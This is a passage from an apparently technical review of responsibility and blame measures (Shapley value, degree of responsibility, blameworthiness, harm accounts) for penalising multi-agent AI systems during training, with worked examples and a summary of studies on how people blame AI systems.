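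Whether the scores need to add up to a fixed total depends on what the penalty is for. If the agents are splitting a bill for damage, their shares have to add up to the bill. If the aim is to change behaviour, the important quantity is how much an agent's own penalty falls when it acts differently. The six scores of 1 are reasonable for that purpose, because any one of the six voters could have changed the result. Scores that sum to too little are a bigger problem.

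Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner used an example about overfishing to show that their blameworthiness score can assign each agent almost no blame for an outcome the group could have prevented. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives a version in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die. Suppose each fisherman thinks that each of the other 99 has an independent 20% chance of overfishing. One more overfisher makes a difference only if exactly nine others overfish, which has a probability of about 0.0017. Each fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is therefore at most 0.0017, and the hundred scores sum to at most 0.17. But the hundred together could have saved the fish, so the group, treated as a single agent, has a blameworthiness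 close to 1. Scoring the fishermen by the beliefs they should have had would not solve the designer's problem, because their prediction was correct.

Agents that learn side by side can get stuck overfishing. While the others overfish, an agent's blameworthiness hardly changes when it stops, so a penalty based on blameworthiness gives it almost no reason to stop. The degree of responsibility works a little better. If all 100 agents overfish, 90 others would have to stop before any one agent could save the fish by stopping, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/91. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested that this older score might help to divide a group's blame, but left the question open.

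### Scoring the group first

Friedenberg and Halpern start by giving a score to every group of agents. The score has the same form as an individual's blameworthiness, except that the costs include coordination. The whole group of fishermen scores near 0 if no two of them speak the same language, because agreement would be too costly. It scores high if a system of fines would have kept catches down at little cost. The modeller lists the probabilities that each group could have brought about and assigns a cost to each option, without modelling the negotiations themselves.

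Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's score using the Shapley value. Suppose the agents join the group one at a time, and each is assigned the rise in the group's score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders of joining. Friedenberg and Halpern want the shares to add up to the group's score and not to depend on the agents' names. They also require that if an agent adds more to every group in one case than in another, its share is at least as large in the first case. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. If the fishermen are interchangeable and the group's score is 1, each gets 0.01.

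In a longer example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. One of the five thought that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that any *n* members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points, at a cost of 100 each, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. Given those beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would be 0.120. A member who had the same beliefs, including the cost of 2,000, but voted yes would still get 0.022, because she could have pressured the others.

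Doubts about teamwork can raise an agent's share as well as lower it. If the first member thinks social pressure adds only 3*n* points, the committee's score falls to 0.317 but her own rises to 0.079, because her vote matters more when persuasion works less well. Members with different beliefs give different totals, so a designer who wants the penalties to add up has to judge all the agents by the same beliefs and costs.

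Friedenberg and Halpern mention Cooper's 1968 objection that a group's blame may not be divisible at all, just as no ingredient accounts for a definite share of a stew's flavour. This is a problem for anyone who wants to find each agent's true moral share, but less so for a designer who only needs penalties that improve behaviour. Even then, it is not obvious that making the agents' shares add up to the group's blame produces such penalties.

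### Three robots and a shelf

Suppose a shelf falls when the total force on it reaches 3. Robot A pushes with force 2, robots B and C push with force 1 each, and the shelf falls.

If A alone had stood back, the shelf would have stayed up, so A's degree of responsibility is 1. If B alone had stood back, A and C would still have toppled it. B makes a difference only if C stands back, so B's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and C's is 1/2 for the same reason.

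To compute the Shapley value, we consider the six possible orders in which the robots can arrive and, in each, assign the full point to the robot that brings the force up to 3. That robot is B in the order ABC, C in the order ACB, and A in the other four.

| Robot | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Would the shelf stand if this robot alone stood back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 | Yes |
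| B | 1/2 | 1/6 | No |
| C | 1/2 | 1/6 | No |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | |

Suppose the fall does 1 point of damage, the designer subtracts the score from each robot's reward, and A gains 0.8 points of working time by pushing. With the degree of responsibility, A loses 1 point by pushing and learns to stand back. With the Shapley value, A loses only 2/3 of a point, so it learns to push even though the damage exceeds the gain. The designer can correct this by multiplying the penalty by 1.5, but the right multiplier depends on how many agents share the blame. If ten robots must all push to topple a shelf, each gets a Shapley share of 1/10, and the multiplier has to be 10.

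B's case is different, because B cannot save the shelf alone. An outcome penalty therefore gives B no reason to stand back while the others push. A penalty based on either responsibility score does, because standing back cuts B's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 0 and its Shapley value from 1/6 to 0. If B stands back, the fall depends on both A and C. C's degree of responsibility then rises from 1/2 to 1 and its Shapley value from 1/6 to 1/2, which gives C a stronger reason to stand back. If both do, the shelf stays up. Either score can therefore get B and C out of the fishermen's trap, provided the penalty outweighs what B gains by pushing. For the same reason, however, C can lower its own score by recruiting B as an accomplice.

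### What a rule for dividing blame can guarantee

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, asked which properties such a rule can have at the same time. (Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, took a similar approach to scores for individuals and groups, measured in units of probability.) Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a team that shares one reward. The amount to divide is the team's shortfall, which is the return of the best joint policy minus the return of the policy the team actually followed. They define several properties, including these:

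- **Efficiency:** the agents' blame adds up to the shortfall.
- **Validity:** the total never exceeds the shortfall, though it may be less.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent gets no blame if improving its policy would not have helped, whichever other agents improved theirs.
- **Performance monotonicity:** with the other agents' policies fixed, an agent never gets more blame for a policy that earns the team at least as much.

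Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for dividing blame satisfies efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The Shapley value satisfies the first three, so it cannot satisfy performance monotonicity.

For example, suppose two robots can earn 10 points by lifting a crate together. Robot 1 can instead earn 4 points by carrying boxes by itself, whatever robot 2 does, but the team gets nothing if robot 1 tries to lift the crate alone. Robot 2 is standing idle, so robot 1 does best to carry boxes.

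| Robot 1's choice while robot 2 is idle | Team's points | Robot 1's marginal contribution | Robot 1's Shapley value | Robot 1's average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry boxes | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Lift alone | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Under the Shapley value, robot 1 gets less blame for lifting alone, which earns nothing, than for carrying boxes. When it lifts alone, the shortfall is 10, but robot 2 could have closed the whole gap by helping, so robot 2 is assigned 8 and robot 1 only 2. When robot 1 carries boxes, the shortfall is 6, and neither robot could have closed it without the other, so each is assigned 3. In effect, robot 1 gets credit for lifting because that choice would have been good if robot 2 had helped.

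The marginal contribution avoids this. It blames each agent for what the team could have gained if that agent had changed its policy while the others kept theirs, so it is performance-monotonic. Its weakness is the fishermen's problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method in an environment where the reward per step is +1 if at least *m* of four agents choose 1, and −1 otherwise. All four choose 0 at every step, so the shortfall is 2 per step. The totals below are for a single step and follow from the definitions. They include the Banzhaf index, which works like the Shapley value but gives every group of other agents the same weight.

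| Agents needed (*m*) | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 |

Under marginal contribution, the team's total blame is four times the shortfall when one agent could have fixed everything, and zero when two had to act together. The Banzhaf index also assigns too much blame in two of the four cases.

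The last column shows average participation, the compromise that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose. For each possible group of agents, this method calculates how much the group could have improved the result and divides that amount equally among the members whose choices can matter. It then averages the shares over all the groups. The total blame it assigns never exceeds the shortfall, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies as long as the set of agents whose choices can matter stays the same. However, it assigns very little blame when many agents have to coordinate.

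Performance monotonicity takes the other agents' policies as fixed. Requiring it is reasonable if robot 2 is a machine nobody can retrain, but less clearly right if both robots are learning. Suppose the designer trains both robots from the crate example on blame alone. Under the Shapley value, lifting reduces each robot's blame whatever the other does, so they end up lifting the crate together for 10 points. Under the marginal contribution, neither has a reason to move from 4 points, since neither can improve the result alone. Average participation works well in both situations here. Robot 1 carries boxes while robot 2 is idle. If robot 2 is learning, it can reduce its blame by starting to lift, and robot 1 then has a reason to join it. One example is weak evidence about larger teams, but it suggests that a designer should first settle which agents will be learning.

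A designer also has to estimate the agents' policies, and errors in the estimates can put blame on the wrong agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a single best estimate typically over-blamed an agent, and that the excess blame grew with the uncertainty. They recommend giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with what is known about the policies. This protects agents from unfair penalties, but the total blame shrinks as the evidence gets worse.

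### Agents that act many times

Warehouse robots act many times, see only part of the building and react to one another. Researchers model this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, in which each agent chooses its actions based on its own observations. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) represents such a process as a structural causal model with a variable for each action at each step.

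In this setting, Chockler and Halpern's score becomes *m*/*k*, where *k* is the number of actions that must change for the outcome to change, and *m* is the number of those actions that belong to the agent and form part of the cause. If the outcome has several causes, the agent gets the highest score among them. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that this ignores how many causes the agent takes part in, which is evidence of its power over the outcome.

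They also object that an agent can lower its score by being ready to do wrong again. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass and takes the first. If the assassin would have let the second chance pass, only one action has to change to save the victim, and the score is 1. If not, two actions have to change, and the score falls to 1/2. Their own version leaves actions the agent would have taken out of *k*, so the assassin scores 1 either way.

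Their version then averages over all the causes, with weights that the designer chooses. For the three robots and the shelf, the causes are A's push alone, and B's and C's pushes together. With equal weights, A scores (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, while B and C each score (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4. These scores add up to 1, but the method does not guarantee that.

Testing for causation needs care when agents react to one another. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death because, holding the assassin's choice of wine fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink was unprotected. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rule out an action as a cause if changing only the actions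 held fixed in its test would have prevented the outcome. Moving the poison to the water would have saved the victim without any change to the bodyguard's choice, so only the assassin's act remains a cause.

They tested the definitions on a card game called Goofspiel, with two agents playing by fixed rules against two opponents. In one five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw, they found 19 combinations of a cause and a contingency that explained why the agents had not won. Across 250 games, correcting the causes that the older definitions picked out changed the agents' responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the scoring method. Their search tried every combination of alternative cards and assumed full knowledge of the players' policies and the random noise, so it would not scale to a busy warehouse.

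### Weighing reward against responsibility

An agent that is penalised for its responsibility for an outcome will weigh the penalty against its reward, and in a team the best balance depends on what the other agents do. Mu and Najib (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They start from a test in tort law, under which an agent is responsible if it is a necessary element of a set of agents whose conduct was sufficient for the outcome. To quantify this, they assign each group of agents the lowest probability the outcome could have had if the group's members had acted as they did and everyone else had tried to prevent it. They then use the Shapley value to divide the total among the agents.

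In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction. If car 1 brakes, it stops with probability 0.8, and if car 2 brakes, it stops with probability 0.4. A crash happens if neither stops. Suppose neither brakes, so that a crash is certain. With car 1's conduct fixed, the best that car 2 could have done was to brake, for a 0.6 chance of a crash. With car 2's conduct fixed, car 1 could have brought the chance down to 0.2. If both had braked, it would have been 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The shares are

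- car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. The shares sum to 0.88, since nobody could have removed the remaining 0.12. (Mu, Najib and their colleague Nir Oren had an earlier measure, in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). It gives separate scores for making an outcome unavoidable and for failing to avoid it, with no guarantee that the shares add up.)

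The new measure gives the same numbers as the Shapley rule in the 2021 study if the chance of a crash replaces the lost return. It therefore has the same weakness, which is that an agent can sometimes lower its score by making the outcome more likely.

Mu and Najib let each agent maximise its expected reward minus λ times its degree of responsibility. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. For the two cars, with λ = 10, they report an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. These probabilities are unreliable because the formula behind them gives both cars a responsibility of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts the values of 0.64 and 0.24 above. A simpler version using the original definition shows how the method works.

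| Who brakes | Chance of a crash | Car 1's responsibility | Car 2's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only car 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only car 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a car that brakes loses 1 point for the delay, and λ is again 10. Car 1 avoids a penalty of at least 4.8 by braking, so it brakes. Car 2 then avoids a penalty of only 0.8, so it drives on, and the chance of a crash is 0.2. Both cars brake only if λ is above 12.5. An outcome penalty that took 10 points from each car per crash would lead to the same choices, and its threshold would also be 12.5. Unlike the outcome penalty, the responsibility penalty takes no points for crashes that happen when both cars brake. Mu and Najib calculate what ideal agents would do and leave learning agents to future work.

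### Gaps and diffusion

A designer may prefer a simple rule that penalises only the agents that could have prevented the outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study a strict version, in which an agent is responsible if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. When a bad outcome occurs, there is a responsibility gap if no agent meets this condition and diffusion of responsibility if several do.

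One example of a responsibility gap is a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. For the opening ceremony, the team needs a woman and a man in matching colours. The three choose their colours separately, and one arrives in red, one in white and one in blue, so the organisers disqualify them. No dancer could have guaranteed a match alone, so none of them is responsible for the disqualification.

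The gap closes if the dancers choose in turn and each sees the earlier choices. If Ann goes first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a failure and responsibility is diffused. If Ann goes last, only she can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible. A designer who controls the order in which robots commit to their moves could use the same method to make a single robot responsible for each accident.

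Having agents act in turn does not always close a responsibility gap, in which no single agent could have prevented the outcome. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer help, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. The same gap arises if the governor decides first. It also arises when any two of three robots can topple a shelf and the first two to move both push it. Neither could have ruled out a fall by standing back, because the other two robots could still have pushed, and the third moves too late to matter. The Shapley value leaves no gap here, since it assigns half the responsibility to each of the first two robots if the third stands back.

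Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion of responsibility as undesirable because people who share it tend to blame each other or wait for someone else to act. Whether trained agents have the same problem depends on whether the designer divides the penalty among them. Suppose fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Each factory has a full incentive to stop if it pays for all the damage, but splitting the bill halves that incentive and so creates a bystander effect.

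The strict rule also penalises agents for standing by. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance separate this strategic responsibility from responsibility for actually causing an outcome. A guard who loads the gun that another guard fires is part of the cause of a death. A doctor whose absence leads to a death could have prevented it, but in their account doing nothing is never an actual cause. They give yes-or-no verdicts rather than scores.

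For a few robots, a designer can look for gaps and diffusion by listing every combination of moves. That list can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Jiang and Naumov show that describing the system more compactly does not make the check easy. Even when each agent acts once in a fixed order, deciding whether a system is free of diffusion is complete for the complexity class Π₂, and deciding whether it is free of gaps is complete for Π₃, one level higher. Computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for either problem. Surprisingly, deciding whether a system is free of both is only as hard as deciding whether it is free of diffusion.

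## Cases in which the score seems wrong

Causation researchers test their definitions on short stories in which most people agree about the answer. A designer can test a penalty on the same stories before training anything, which takes little work because each story has only a few variables. A score that disagrees with the common judgement may still be useful for training, since some of those judgements are about punishment rather than prevention.

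### Two fires in one forest

A careless camper leaves a fire burning in a dry forest, and an arsonist drops a match there. Either fire alone would have burned the forest down, so *FF* = max(*C*, *A*), with *C* = 1 and *A* = 1. (*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) also tests its method on a story about camping in a dry forest.) Most people would call both the camper and the arsonist causes. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) describes this as the intuitive verdict when either of two independent events would have been enough to produce the outcome. The scores assign the camper very different values.

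| Score | Camper's score |
|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, 2005 definition | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility, modified definition, counting parts of causes | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility, modified definition, counting only whole causes | 0 |
| Blameworthiness, if the camper was 90% sure of the arsonist | 0.1 |
| Blameworthiness, if the camper was certain of the arsonist | 0 |
| Beckers's 2023 score, if the camper was certain of the arsonist | α |
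| Counterfactual harm (default action: no campfire) | 0 |
| Causal account of harm | 0 |

The modified definition makes only the two fires together a cause, as with the lightning and the match. Halpern replies that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under the definition, so the camper still counts. But the causal account of harm requires the camper's act to be a cause by itself, which it was not.

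Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend the blameworthiness score of zero with an example in which Jones votes for Smith, and the army will install Smith if he loses the election. If the army is certain to succeed, they think it reasonable that Jones has no blame for the result. They add that nobody could be certain of this, so in practice the score will be above zero. That is true, but the score may be very small. A camper who is 99% sure of the arsonist scores 0.01, and a robot working among predictable machines could often be that sure.

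### The loader and the gang

Counting parts of causes gives the camper a sensible score, but it creates trouble elsewhere. In a story from Halpern and Pearl, *L* loads *B*'s gun, *B* does not shoot, and *C* shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. They say that loading the gun was not a cause of the death, and Beckers agrees. He then changes one detail, so that *C* shoots only if *B* does not:

- *C* = 1 − *B*
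- *D* = max(min(*L*, *B*), *C*)

In the actual case, *L* = 1, *B* = 0, *C* = 1 and *D* = 1. If *L* had not loaded the gun and *B* had pulled the trigger, *B*'s gun would have been empty, *C* would have held fire, and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved the prisoner, so under the modified definition the loading and *B*'s restraint together are a cause. The loader therefore scores 1/2 for the death, even though the loaded gun never fired. The 2005 definition gives the same score.

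A designer who uses the modified definition therefore has no good rule about parts of causes, because counting parts penalizes the loader, while counting only whole causes gives the camper no penalty.

Whether the loader should be penalized depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the loader thought *B* was 90% likely to shoot, loading the gun raised the probability of death from 0.1 to 1, so its blameworthiness is 0.9. That score is wrong for deciding who killed the prisoner, but reasonable for teaching an agent not to load guns for people who are likely to use them.

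Beckers's other example, taken from Rosenberg and Glymour, concerns an obedient gang. The leader shoots a victim (*D* = 1), a follower copies the leader (*X* = *D*), and either shot alone would have killed the victim (*Y* = max(*X*, *D*)). If the leader had not fired, the follower would not have either, so the leader's act is a cause by itself. The follower's act is not, because the leader's shot was enough to kill the victim. It also can't be part of a joint cause with the leader's act, because the minimality condition, AC3, excludes anything the leader's act does not need in order to be a cause. The modified definition therefore gives the leader a score of 1 and the follower 0, a result that Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable". Under the 2005 definition, the follower scores 1/2.

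This structure could easily arise in a warehouse where several robots copy a lead robot. The followers would never be penalized for anything they did along with the leader. But a more detailed model can remove the problem. If the leader's order and the leader's shot are separate variables, one can hold the order fixed and change both shots. The victim then survives, the two shots together are a cause, and the follower scores 1/2. Halpern wrote in 2015 that extra variables, or the normality conditions described below, can handle most counterexamples to the 2005 definition, but that these repairs "do not always seem so satisfactory".

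### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The main rival to these definitions in legal theory is Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome. It handles the forest fire easily, since the campfire was sufficient by itself. Beckers shows that it has trouble with two assassins, the first of whom is slightly faster. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses and so avoids the second:

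- *H*₁ = *A*₁
- *H*₂ = min(*A*₂, 1 − *H*₁)
- *V* = max(*H*₁, *H*₂)

If the test allows only direct causes, the first assassin's shot is not a cause of death. Every sufficient set must include the bullet's hitting (*H*₁ = 1), and the shot then adds nothing. Letting causes form a chain fixes this, since the shot causes the hit and the hit causes the death, but it gives the wrong result when the first assassin doesn't shoot and the second kills the victim. Not shooting causes the first bullet not to hit, which helps the second bullet to hit, which causes the death. The chained test therefore counts the first assassin's restraint as a cause of death, and a penalty based on it would punish an agent for refusing to shoot.

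Beckers keeps the chain but also requires that some alternative would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or part of it. Shooting would have caused the death along part of the chain, so the restraint no longer counts as a cause. As expected, his definition also counts the follower as a cause but not the loader.

Another objection to the NESS test, from Halpern, is that Wright never defines "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright says the poisoning and the drinking were not sufficient for her death, because she also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern answers that they were sufficient, since she dies whether or not she is alive at that moment. A computer cannot apply the test until someone defines sufficiency, as Beckers does with the equations of a causal model.

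### A hundred doctors

The score can seem wrong for omissions because many people may have failed to do the same thing. A hospital has 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to treat Billy. None of them treats him, and he stays sick. If the model has a variable for whether each doctor treats Billy, all 100 have degree of responsibility 1, because any one of them could have cured him, but most people would blame only the assigned doctor.

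One answer is to leave the other 99 doctors out of the model, but then somebody has to decide in advance whose omissions matter. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) instead adds information about what normally happens. In Halpern's later version with Christopher Hitchcock, the modeller ranks "worlds" (complete assignments of values to the variables) by how normal they are. A contingency then counts only if it leads to a world at least as normal as the actual one.

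In the doctors example, the modeller ranks three worlds from most to least normal: the assigned doctor treats Billy, nobody treats him, and some other doctor treats him. The assigned doctor still scores 1, because the world in which this doctor treats Billy is more normal than what happened. The other 99 doctors score 0.

Halpern argues that such a ranking is needed because the equations cannot contain enough information. In an example from Hitchcock, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation is the same as the one for the forest fire, with different labels. Any definition based only on the equations must therefore treat the bodyguard like the camper, and the 2005 definition gives the bodyguard half the credit for the victim's survival even though there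 was no poison. With a ranking in which poisoning is abnormal, the bodyguard scores 0.

The ranking can also reproduce a legal rule about later wrongdoers. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is legally a cause of the fire, but she is not if Bob drops it maliciously. A designer would have to decide whether to copy this rule for an AI agent that leaves a hazard for others to exploit.

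The drawback is that a modeller can now make any cause disappear by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world that would reveal it. Halpern acknowledges this worry and suggests basing the ranking on statistical frequency, morality, conventions or law. For instance, a seat belt that breaks in a crash counts as a cause if it fell short of the legal standard. Otherwise, the force of the crash counts as a cause. Written standards seem the safest choice for training. Frequency is riskier because if robots usually stand by, standing by would count as normal.

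Blameworthiness is 1 for every doctor who knew that nobody else would treat Billy, unless treating him would have been a serious burden. Counterfactual harm distinguishes the assigned doctor from the others without a normality ranking if the default action is "treat" for the assigned doctor and "do nothing" for the rest. A default utility can't distinguish them because it belongs to Billy and is the same for every doctor, so the causal account of harm would need the normality ranking.

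### Harm that would have happened anyway

Preemption is also the standard objection to counterfactual accounts of harm. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him had he been alive. With *H* for the heart attack, *C* for the cannonball's arrival, *S* for death by heart attack and *K* for death by cannonball, the equations are:

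- *S* = *H*
- *K* = min(*C*, 1 − *S*)
- *D* = max(*S*, *K*)

Batman would still have died without the heart attack, so the heart attack's counterfactual harm is 0. The causal account holds *K* at its actual value of 0, so Batman survives without the heart attack. The harm is then 1 if being alive has utility 1 and is the default.

In a version by Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees, whom a nearby rebel group was about to massacre. The drone did no counterfactual harm compared with holding fire. Richens and colleagues can avoid this result by choosing which causal paths to count, as they did for the stolen golf clubs. Beckers and colleagues object that this approach includes no method for choosing the paths, so a modeller can pick whichever ones yield the desired answer. The objection has some force, but normality rankings and default utilities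 give the modeller similar freedom.

Disagreements about the default are harder to settle with a better definition. Suppose an AI system overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies, although the system is more accurate than doctors overall. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved. The hospital compares it only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the system. The harm is large under the family's default but may be zero under the hospital's. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it shows exactly what the two sides disagree about, but a designer still has to choose a default.

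They also criticise default actions with the case of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a very rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is 0, even though the doctor plainly harmed the patient. For training, a score of 0 seems acceptable, because a penalty for a reaction nobody could have foreseen would mostly add noise.

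Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

### The man on the side track

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's trolley case, the equations are *O*₁ = 1 − *A* for the five deaths and *O*₂ = *A* for the one, where *A* = 1 if the agent pulls the lever. If costs are equal, an agent who pulls it is fully blameworthy for the one man's death, even though most people think it reasonable to pull the lever. The other scores seem wrong for the same reason. The degree of responsibility is 1, Beckers's 2023 score is 1 + α, and under both accounts of harm, the agent's harm is the man's whole loss.

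Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that intention makes the difference. The agent would have pulled the lever even if the man had been sure to survive, so the death was a side effect. In the "loop" variant, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People usually judge pulling the lever less acceptable in this variant. The definition of intention matches that judgment if the model has a single variable for the man's being hit and killed, because the agent then intends the death. If hitting and killing are separate variables, the agent intends only to hit him.

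Reducing the penalty for unintended harm would be dangerous in training. By this test, a delivery robot that runs over a pedestrian on the fastest route does not intend the death, because it would have taken the same route if the pedestrian had been safe. The penalty is supposed to prevent such accidents.

Weighting the outcomes is simpler. In the model above, pulling the lever and doing nothing both score 1, because a single variable covers all five deaths. If the designer scores each death separately, pulling scores 1 and doing nothing scores 5, so full blame for the man's death does not stop the agent from saving the five. If the designer uses counterfactual harm with "do nothing" as the default, the penalty weight λ must be chosen carefully. Pulling then does 1 unit of harm for a net gain of four lives, so an agent that subtracts λ times the harm from that gain pulls the lever only if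 λ is below 4.

### What people judge

Experiments give some support to the idea behind the degree of responsibility. Halpern cites work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggesting that people consider how many changes would make an act decisive. A later study found that people also consider how many different ways the act could become decisive, which the score ignores.

People's judgements also depend on what each agent could expect of the other. Beckers discusses experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people hold an agent who acts typically more responsible when either of two acts suffices, but hold the atypical agent more responsible when the outcome needs both. The degree of responsibility cannot reproduce this pattern because it gives the two agents equal scores in each case, whereas Beckers's score and blameworthiness both can. If one assassin shoots 90% of the time and the other 10%,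 and the death requires both shots, the unreliable assassin has a blameworthiness of 0.9 and the reliable one 0.1. If either shot suffices, the reliable assassin has 0.9 and the unreliable one 0.1.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies on harm involving AI systems. Fifty people from the UK and US took part in the first, and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to hacking bank accounts. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much each agent caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the loss. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that agent.

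The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the AI decides | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The means: the user asks only for money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, but they blamed the user far more. A but-for test would treat the two alike, and so would the degree of responsibility, which is 1 for each if both were necessary for the loss.

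In the third study, the user and the AI swapped roles. A human who carried out an order to hack the accounts was rated 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that did the same. The fourth study added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal, and their ratings of the user fell while those of the AI barely changed. The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, the user's causality rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, although the user had done the same thing in both cases.

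These ratings are opinions about one kind of story, and Carro and Lagnado note that they may not generalise beyond the two countries. Even if they do, a designer has reason not to copy them, because a penalty fitted to them would be smaller for a crime an AI agent committed on a user's orders than for one it chose itself. The agent would then have less reason to refuse the orders.

### Which tests each score passes

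The table assumes that the camper, the faster assassin and the follower are certain of what the others will do, and that α is above 0. The first, second and fourth tests require a score above 0, and the others require a score of 0.

| Score | Camper | Faster assassin | Loader | Gang follower | Unassigned doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, 2005 definition | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Only with normality |
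| Responsibility, modified definition, counting parts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Only with normality |
| Blameworthiness | Fail | Fail | Fail if *B* seemed likely to shoot | Fail | Fail unless treating is costly |
| Beckers's 2023 score | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Counterfactual harm (default: do nothing) | Fail | Only with a choice of paths | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Causal account of harm | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Only with normality |

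The degree of blame is an average of degrees of responsibility, so it has the same weaknesses as the underlying definition. Beckers's score does best, but the comparison favours it because he chose several of these examples to argue for his own definition. Blameworthiness does worst because most of the tests are about who caused an outcome, which is not what it measures.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of actual cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still uses Halpern's modified definition, as does *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which also lists refinements and rivals from 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2025. Beckers (2026) examines seven definitions that Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published between 2020 and 2025. He proves that the newest is equivalent to an earlier one that they had presented as a different kind of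 theory. He also shows that they changed their view of what separates preemption from a mere switch, which alters only the route to an outcome, and so reached different verdicts on several variants. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

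## Building the causal model and computing the score

To score a real accident under any of the definitions, the designer chooses the variables, writes or learns an equation for each one, works out the context from the record of the episode, searches for contingencies, and averages over whatever is still uncertain. The search takes most of the computing time. Mistakes in the earlier steps are hard to notice because the program still returns a plausible number.

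### Choosing the variables and the outcome

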